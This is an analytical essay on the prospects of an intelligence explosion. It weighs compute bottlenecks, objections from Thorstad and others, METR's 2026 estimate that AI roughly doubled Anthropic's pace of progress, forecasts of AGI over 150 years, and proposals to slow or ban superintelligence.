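K is the computing power available for research, L is research labour and Y is the pace of progress, all measured relative to today. The halves give the two inputs equal weight. The substitution parameter, ρ, determines how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1, Y is the average of the two, and enough labour makes up for any shortage of computing power. As ρ approaches 0, Y approaches the square root of K × L, so extra labour always helps, but each addition helps less.

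Y has a ceiling when ρ is below 0. If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ approaches 0 and Y cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2, that is 2⁵, or 32. The table shows how many times faster progress would become with more labour and the same chips.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
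| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

Davidson sets out this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and reports that economists' estimates of ρ for the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI had used −0.4, a figure for American manufacturing, to argue that a software-only explosion would end early. At that value, unlimited labour would still allow a year's progress in about nine weeks at first. Progress would then slow, because ideas would keep getting harder to find after more labour had stopped helping. Whitfill and Wu show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that if ρ is negative and the stock of chips is fixed, growth can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible.

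Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure ρ for AI research, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to researchers' pay, these companies used more of it per employee, and the size of that shift indicates how readily computing and labour can replace each other. When computing is measured as raw power, the shift implies a ρ of about 0.6, which means no ceiling. But experiments on models of nearly the largest size cost more as models grow. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many such experiments a company could run, they found that labour could not replace them to any measurable degree.

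The data are too weak to decide between these answers. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing, and final training runs 10%. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the result if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

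Davidson thinks the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. His best argument is that more efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips, so the input that was assumed to be fixed can grow. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell. This is hard to reconcile with a strict bottleneck, and it is evidence about AI, unlike the figures from manufacturing.

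He also points out that economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Davidson's claim that a ceiling below tenfold is implausible is weaker support because it relies on researchers' intuitions about the question in dispute.

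Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in less than a year, despite any bottleneck. The early stages seem less in doubt. In the table, ten times the labour makes progress 2.8 times faster at ρ = −0.2 and 3.2 times faster at ρ = 0, so the bottleneck would make little difference until the AI workforce had become enormous.

### Work that still needs people

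These calculations assume that AI can do all the research. Tadepalli considers the period when some of it still needs people, and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI does with a given amount of computing on the tasks it can perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks. An explosion therefore needs both to improve fast enough, and each has its own ratio with a threshold of 1.

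Tadepalli estimates the capability ratio from METR's time horizons. On his assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. His central estimate for the ratio is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, while the efficiency ratio of 1.07 is only slightly above it. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations. An explosion happened in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

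Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and including it would make an explosion less likely. It also leaves out AI with better research judgement than any person, which could make an explosion more likely. Finally, it assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon, which is doubtful for research that can't be scored automatically.

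Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, raised research productivity by 15%. Scores on the index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, so productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over that period to reach the threshold. Anthropic's engineers have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, which works out at 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high, but they also think the gain per point is growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

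### Thorstad's wider case

Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, his term for the claim that self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period and become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He gives five premises.

1. Sustained growth of this kind is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find.
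3. A single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process.
4. Finite resources and the laws of physics eventually stop rapid growth.
5. Intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power and memory behind it.

He concludes that nobody should have much confidence in the hypothesis unless its defenders can overcome all this, and that so far they haven't.

The demand for extraordinary evidence is fair for the claim as Thorstad defines it. Showing that a few years of progress could fit into several months would take much less evidence. Thorstad allows that the growing difficulty of finding ideas may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Since estimates of λ/β fall on both sides of 1, a period of acceleration would not be extraordinary once AI could do all the research.

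Thorstad illustrates bottlenecks with an example based on work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If a company can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm but not the rest, the whole can become at most ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect AI to help with some parts of model training more than others, which could produce a growth spurt that soon ends. For example, if the low-level code that runs on a chip is 50% efficient, research can at most double its speed. A company could respond by moving its AI researchers to whichever part was slowest. That would help with software, but not with a power station that takes years to build.

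Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power, citing work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Part of this difference comes from the choice of scale, as with chess ratings. The feedback loop can also work without AI becoming more intelligent, because greater efficiency alone lets a company run more AI researchers. Thorstad's premise is a stronger objection to the idea that such a workforce would soon produce something vastly more intelligent than people.

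Thorstad also examines two philosophers' arguments for the hypothesis. David Chalmers proposed that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but much worse at designing computers. Both points seem right, and Chalmers's example can't show that returns would stay high over many generations of AI.

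Nick Bostrom calculates the rate of AI progress by dividing the effort that goes into improving AI by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it further. If capability had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort, recalcitrance must have been falling as capability rose. Once AI supplied the effort itself, the rate of progress would be proportional to the square of capability. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, because research on chips had to grow about 18-fold. He is correct, but given a three-million-fold gain in transistors, this only lowers the exponent from 2 to about 1.8, which is still explosive. To defeat Bostrom's argument, Thorstad needs his other claim, that transistor counts are a poor measure of intelligence.

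### Progress across a whole economy

The writers Magnus Vinding and Brian Tomasik question whether a single machine or company could run the loop. A modern chip depends on a worldwide network of suppliers, toolmakers and customers, and no person or firm has more than a fraction of the know-how. In their view, technology improves because the whole network improves, and exceptional intelligence in one place is only one of many contributions. They therefore expect AI to take over the work piece by piece and growth to be gradual, with no single system getting far ahead of the rest of the world.

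The low ratio for the whole economy supports them, since new ideas alone could not sustain acceleration at 0.31. But an economy could still have a dramatic burst of progress without a self-sustaining explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives mental labour a weight of 0.7 in research, with physical inputs such as laboratories making up the rest. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, a thousandfold increase in mental labour, with no more laboratories, would at first make technology advance 38 times as fast. After technology had doubled once, it would be advancing about seven times as fast as before the increase, and after a second doubling only about 1.4 times as fast.

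The wider economy also adds feedback loops. More capable AI raises output or a company's revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI. Davidson and three economists, whose work Cunningham and colleagues build on, showed that loops too weak to sustain acceleration separately can sustain it together. For instance, if the software loop had a strength of 0.6 and the economic loops added 0.5, the total would be 1.1, above the threshold of 1.

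Vinding and Tomasik's objection is weaker for software. If a company could run millions of AI researchers, they could divide the work among themselves as people in an economy do, and they wouldn't need a worldwide supply chain to develop algorithms. But once further progress depended on new chips and factories, the company would have to wait for that supply chain.

### Slow organisations

Slow adoption is distinct from slow progress in AI itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard advanced AI as transformative, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than its capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI use in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. Cunningham and colleagues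 cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives that fits this view. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

None of this rules out an intelligence explosion. An AI company can use a new system for its own research on the day it finishes training, even if hospitals and courts have not yet adopted the previous one. Cunningham and colleagues think it more likely that AI will accelerate first in narrow areas where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. It could then improve its own algorithms very quickly while remaining much slower at work that involves messy data or real-world trials.

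Slow organisations could still hold back AI capability by limiting the money for chips and the permission to build data centres. AI companies pay for chips with revenue or investment, and widespread adoption would bring in more of both. They also need places to put the chips, and local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. These limits would matter most if software alone could not sustain an intelligence explosion and progress depended on a growing supply of computing power.

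Kapoor and colleagues therefore give a better reason to expect delays in new factories, medical treatments and launch sites than in superintelligence.

### Physical ceilings

Thorstad takes his examples of physical limits from computer chips. By 2022, the smallest transistors were only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly makes circuits overheat. These are limits on the present way of making chips, not on computing in general.

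The laws of physics would not stop the loop anywhere near human level. The best-known general limit on computing comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. A current AI chip uses very roughly 10⁻¹² joules per arithmetic operation, hundreds of millions of times as much. The real gap is smaller, because one operation can erase many bits, but it still leaves room for enormous improvement. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle use even less energy. In 2000 another physicist, Seth Lloyd, calculated that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, though only in conditions like those inside a nuclear explosion.

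More practical limits could stop the loop much earlier. Ord points out that even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and that the best possible neural network may use its chips inefficiently. AI may also lack training data for skills that people rarely write down. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict some chaotic systems. Which limit comes first may depend on the AI that starts the process, so two intelligence explosions could end at very different levels.

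Energy also limits growth. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries nearly 10,000 times as much power as humanity now uses, so computing on the ground could grow by a few orders of magnitude before it ran short. After that, it would have to expand into space. The Sun is only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, but Ord notes that growth beyond the solar system would be slow. No ship can travel faster than light, so the volume of space within reach can grow no faster than the cube of the time spent travelling.

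## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

AI companies already use AI for much of their research, so the loop has partly begun. The best evidence of its strength comes from Anthropic, whose models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had been a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. People still direct the work there. The doubling could be the first stage of an intelligence explosion or a large one-time gain.

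### METR's study of Anthropic

The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what the team saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, training compute, spending on AI agents and documents about research that AI had done by itself. METR relied on Anthropic's scores for the unreleased models because, as Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out, it did not have unrestricted access to them.

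METR's main public measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and other evidence, some of which it could not publish, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

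METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's own earlier figure of 1.7, which appeared in the technical document for the company's Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), this is because METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which finished training between July and October 2026.

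METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would now be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace, which means AI makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast.

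This helps explain an apparent conflict with Anthropic's August risk report. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said there that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its speed. Anthropic was comparing its research speed with what it would currently be without AI, while METR compared overall progress with the past, so both statements could be true. METR still judged that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL. In a separate review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's risk report (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

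Anthropic's safety policy has another threshold, for "dramatically accelerated" progress. The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already reached it. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the study. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

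### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

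Readers therefore have to trust METR for much of the case. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for the study free of charge. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR disclosed all this itself, and acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

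The public part of the evidence is less precise than the confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR had seen other evidence when it settled on a doubling, so someone who has only the index has less reason to prefer 1.9 to 1.4.

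The index also consists mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to check. AI tends to improve fastest on such tasks, so the figure may exaggerate progress on research that requires judgement. However, Anthropic's models now correctly answer nearly all the questions on some benchmarks, which would hide an acceleration because the scores have little room left to rise.

METR says that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like a speed-up. The wider field has also accelerated by this much before, when AI systems were contributing little to research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. That earlier change can't explain the new one, because the baseline METR uses for comparison begins in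 March 2024 and already includes nearly all of the faster period, but it shows that the pace of progress can almost double without a feedback loop.

### Why twice the progress takes about nine times the labour

METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely, because progress depends on more than research labour. A calculation shows how much more.

Suppose effective compute used to double four times a year, twice from extra training compute and twice from better algorithms. Twice the rate of progress would mean eight doublings a year. If extra training compute still accounts for only two, better algorithms must account for the other six, three times as many as before.

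If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, and only labour has grown faster than usual, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. The table applies the same assumptions to other amounts.

| Research labour compared with before | Pace of algorithmic progress | Pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
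| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 25 times | 5 times | 3 times |

Doubling every researcher's output would therefore speed up overall progress by only about a fifth. This estimate depends on how much of past progress came from algorithms. If two-thirds did, doubling the overall pace would take about six times the labour instead of nine.

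Cotra reasons in the same way and arrives at a range of 4 to 9, allowing for doubt about the size and cause of the speed-up. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the figure today may be about 10. That would mean each researcher gets ten days' work done every day, which is a bigger gain than nine new colleagues would usually bring, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

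The calculation also magnifies METR's uncertainty. An overall speed-up of 1.3 would need about 2.6 times the labour and a speed-up of 3 would need 25 times, so a range of speed-ups that looks fairly narrow corresponds to a nearly tenfold difference in how much AI multiplies labour. If AI caused only 80% of a doubling, it would have to multiply labour by about seven.

If labour and computing power could replace each other only very poorly (ρ = −1 in the formula used earlier), even unlimited labour could at most double the pace of algorithmic progress. A tripling caused mainly by AI labour would therefore rule out a computing bottleneck this severe, but not a milder one that takes effect later.

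### Self-reports and METR's developer trials

Anthropic's staff do report gains of roughly the size this calculation requires. In informal polls on the company's Slack in October, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the median answer for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was 2, and the average for Mythos Preview was 4. According to the Indian Express, the October figure was double that for the later Mythos 5, which implies about 6 for that model.

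METR considers the polls very weak evidence because staff answered them with little thought, and because time saved by one person doesn't speed up the company if that person then waits for a meeting or a free chip. METR had made similar complaints in May about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, which had a small sample, coarse answer options and questionable framing. It is also unclear what respondents mean by "12 times". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the earlier figure of 4 strictly, to mean that the company would be equally happy to lose all AI help if every technical employee worked four times as fast, including in meetings. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful. Few respondents would have had this comparison in mind, and some were perhaps thinking only of their coding.

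METR's own trials are the main reason to distrust such answers. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took about 20% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%. Their reported speed was therefore about 1.5 times their real speed. If Anthropic's staff overestimated in the same proportion, their answer of 12 would become 8, which is still enough for an overall speed-up of 1.9. But there is no particular reason to think the error has stayed the same size, since AI now does far more of the work.

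In August 2025, METR began repeating the trial with newer tools and more developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who volunteered. Those who took part kept some tasks out of the trial. One told METR that they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Others ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could reliably say how long a single task had taken.

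The people and tasks that AI helps most were therefore missing from the data. METR concluded that newer models did speed developers up, probably by more than the raw results suggest, but it had no reliable figure. Self-reports probably overstate the speedup and this kind of trial now probably understates it, which is partly why METR began looking at the progress of a whole company.

Counts of code don't settle the question either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the average engineer there contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose, standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. Even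 if Kwa is right, the table shows that doubling progress takes far more than doubling labour. For progress to double, most of the gain would have to come from outside coding, or from the more capable models Anthropic trained after Kwa wrote.

### What AI can do without help

Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. On its own, it can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life" that it might do so soon.

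Todd describes an earlier survey of 18 Anthropic researchers that had similar results. One thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Nobody thought this possible for Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected that fewer researchers would give these answers about Mythos Preview if it discussed them further with them.

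OpenAI also uses AI heavily. When it published *Research acceleration* (2026) in September, its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for every day they worked themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. This measures how much AI the researchers use, not how much sooner they make discoveries. If a day of machine work achieved as much as a day of human work, OpenAI would have 4.1 times the labour, which on the assumptions in the table would make overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. It probably achieves less, since people have to set the tasks and check the results. The figure is therefore compatible with a modest speed-up, but does not independently confirm a doubling like Anthropic's. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

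An AI that can write code and run experiments makes human researchers much faster, even if it can't tell which experiments are worth running. But AI research still needs people until AI can make that judgment too.

### Steady or explosive

In the growth equation, an explosion requires the pace of progress to keep rising as AI improves. METR's 1.9 is an average over about a year, so it can't show whether the pace is rising. If Anthropic progressed at twice its old pace for 12 months, it would make 24 months' worth of progress. It would make the same amount if its pace rose evenly from 1 to 3 times the old one. In the second year, the steady pace would bring another 24 months' worth, while a pace that kept rising at the same rate would bring 48.

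Successive estimates of the speed-up have risen. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put it at 1.5 or more in the document for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. The figure for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, and adding the newest internal models raised it to 1.9. The rise could reflect a continuing acceleration. It could also reflect a single lasting change of pace in the spring of 2026, because each new model adds more of the faster period to an average that starts in October 2025. From the released models alone, one could argue for a jump at Mythos and no other change in the trend. METR did see signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, which would be better evidence for an explosion, but outsiders can't examine that evidence.

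METR also saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Even if correct, the finding is consistent with progress either staying at a steady doubled pace or speeding up further. METR still thinks the lack of visible obstacles leaves a significant risk of faster acceleration.

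The rise in reported productivity from 2-fold to 12-fold within a year may not mean explosive progress, because Cotra's argument about easy ideas applies here. As ideas get harder to find, AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at double the old pace, and it has to grow faster than that for progress to speed up further. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at roughly a tenfold rise in productivity between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's newest internal models are presumably more capable than Opus 4.8, so their threshold would be higher. A true 12-fold gain might be close to it, but a gain half that size would fall well short.

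A more useful measure would track the share of research work that AI can finish alone. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would finish 1.3 times as fast. If AI did half, it would finish twice as fast, and if AI did 95%, 20 times as fast. So even a fairly steady rise in the share could suddenly accelerate research. The work that AI does worst would delay this, because projects that need a lot of it would still have to wait for people.

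METR found that, as of October 2026, AI had made no highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. This is the clearest evidence that AI could not yet run the whole loop, though it is weak evidence about 2027. If AI began to make such contributions regularly, that would be an early sign that the loop could soon run without waiting for people.

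## The chance over the next 150 years

The chance of an intelligence explosion by 2176 is the chance that AGI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that, if it does, an explosion follows by 2176. Most of this period is too far ahead for current trends to cover.

### What seventy years of failure imply

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson proposed a starting point for the first part. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and has since learned only how much effort goes into it each year and that no one has built AGI. AGI here means software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any person, at no greater cost. Davidson calls this person's forecast a semi-informative prior. It uses general knowledge of how long ambitious research takes, but no evidence about how good AI has become.

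The simplest version treats each year as one attempt with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster chooses a chance for the first year, 1/X. With Davidson's preferred settings, the chance for the next year falls to 1/(X + n) after n years of failure. Seventy years have now passed, so the chance of failing in the coming year is (X + 69)/(X + 70), in the year after that (X + 70)/(X + 71), and so on. In the product of 150 such fractions, each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (X + 69)/(X + 219). The chance of success is the remainder:

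chance of AGI within 150 years = 150/(X + 219)

This gives 47% if X is 100, 29% if X is 300 and 12% if X is 1,000.

The choice of X matters far more than anything else in the formula. In 1956, the formula would have given AGI even odds of arriving within X − 1 years, so an X of 300 means even odds by 2255. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's classic rule for such problems amounts to an X of 2. It gives a 68% chance of AGI in the next 150 years, but it would also have given a 91% chance within the first ten years of research, which is absurdly high for such an ambitious project.

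Davidson looked for better values in comparable cases. He listed 11 major goals that scientists had set for their fields and reached, in a median of 75 years. The list contains only successes, so he allowed for failures and took 1/300 as a cautious figure and 1/50 as an optimistic one. Technologies that transform work and society are rare enough to suggest a chance below 1/130, and mathematicians had settled about 1 in 170 well-known conjectures a year. Davidson considers all these arguments weak. He favours a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value.

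The long record of failure changes the answer surprisingly little. If X is 300, seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. A low estimate from this method comes mostly from assuming at the start that AGI would take many centuries.

Counting effort instead of years raises the estimate, because far more people and computing power now go into AI than in 1956. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' working years and 15% when he counted computing power. After combining several versions and allowing for some chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Nobody can confidently extend the effort-based versions to 2176, because spending on AI can't keep growing at its present rate for that long.

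### Adding what the prior leaves out

A person who came out of isolation today would learn that AI completes software tasks that take people about a week and proves theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. Such systems would be surprising if AGI were still more than 150 years away, though possible, because AI might be very good at work that a computer can check and remain stuck on everything else. They are more likely if AGI arrives within 150 years, so the person has to raise their estimate of that chance. In 2021, Davidson thought that evidence of this kind should lower the forecast for the next few years, because the best systems were then nowhere near AGI.

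By Bayes' rule, if the evidence is eight times as likely in worlds where AGI arrives by 2176 as in worlds where it doesn't, the odds of arrival rise eightfold. Published forecasts give some idea of how large this factor should be. In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, compared Davidson's 20% by 2100 with his own estimate of about two-thirds, for AI that could automate the work behind scientific progress. Going from 20% to two-thirds multiplies the odds by eight, and going from 20% to the LEAP experts' 80% by 2100 multiplies them by 16. These factors are rough because Karnofsky and the LEAP experts used different milestones from Davidson's. The 50 in the last column is an illustration for someone more impressed by recent progress.

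| First-year chance | From past failure alone | Odds × 8 | Odds × 16 | Odds × 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 47% | 88% | 93% | 98% |
| 1/300 | 29% | 76% | 87% | 95% |
| 1/1,000 | 12% | 53% | 69% | 88% |
| 1/3,000 | 5% | 28% | 44% | 71% |

Davidson thought a first-year chance below 1/3,000 would be difficult to justify. Even starting from 1/3,000, someone who gave enough weight to recent progress would think AGI was more likely than not by 2176.

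### An undiscovered difficulty

In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 75% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2045, assuming no catastrophe and no international pause. He also lists reasons it might arrive later. AI may be unable to learn on the job, and its makeshift notes to itself may not make up for that. Progress may slow near the top of the human range, where there is less to train on. A worldwide shortage of computing power, which he expects around 2028, may matter more than he thinks.

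Any of these could delay AGI by years or even decades. But to delay it until 2176, a difficulty would have to remain unsolved for more than twice as long as the field has existed, even though researchers would have much better tools than they have had so far. The most plausible difficulty of this kind is one that nobody has thought of. Before allowing for any evidence, Davidson gave AGI a 10% chance of being impossible, or 20% in his low-end estimate. A chance of about 5% now seems reasonable for any such difficulty preventing AGI until 2176, though this is a judgement.

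### Halts by law or agreement

People could also decide not to build AGI. Several proposals to slow or stop AI development appeared in 2026, and they differ greatly in how long the slowdown or halt is meant to last.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. According to Income Magazine's *Şeful Anthropic cere încetinirea dezvoltării AI*, he proposed independent evaluators with the same access as employees, common standards among the leading companies in democratic countries, and eventually agreements between democratic and authoritarian governments. Companies would keep training models, but Amodei thought that even an extra year or two would help researchers make AI safer. The heads of OpenAI and xAI backed him. He also wanted a narrow waiver from competition law so that rivals could coordinate. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission,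 quoted in The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for such exemptions while lobbying for regulation.

A two-year delay barely changes the chance over 150 years, though it would matter a great deal to someone who expects AGI in 2028. With an X of 300, taking two years out of the formula lowers the result from 28.9% to 28.6%.

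Later that month, Sanders and Casar proposed a permanent American ban on superintelligence in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Their summary defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, so the ban would cover AGI too. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules, and offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar said the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, so it would affect the chance of an intelligence explosion as well as the date of AGI.

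The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The day before Sanders unveiled it, President Trump told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Even if the bill passed, a later Congress could repeal a permanent ban, and Americans will elect about 75 Congresses by 2176. The bill would not bind other countries, although it would commit the United States to seeking similar bans abroad.

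In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set politics and greed aside. A draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would stay in force until people could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

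### Could a halt last a century?

If AGI would otherwise arrive in the 2030s, a halt would have to last about 140 years to delay it beyond the 150-year period. Alexander, who supports the *AI 2040* plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why its designers want to finish within a decade or two.

One reason is that agreements between rivals break down. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine helped to end them, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Another reason is that countries might cheat. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a country which hid the remaining 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion in secret. The third reason is that chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI that now needs a data centre the size of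 a city might eventually need only a university's computers. Governments could not then be sure of finding every project.

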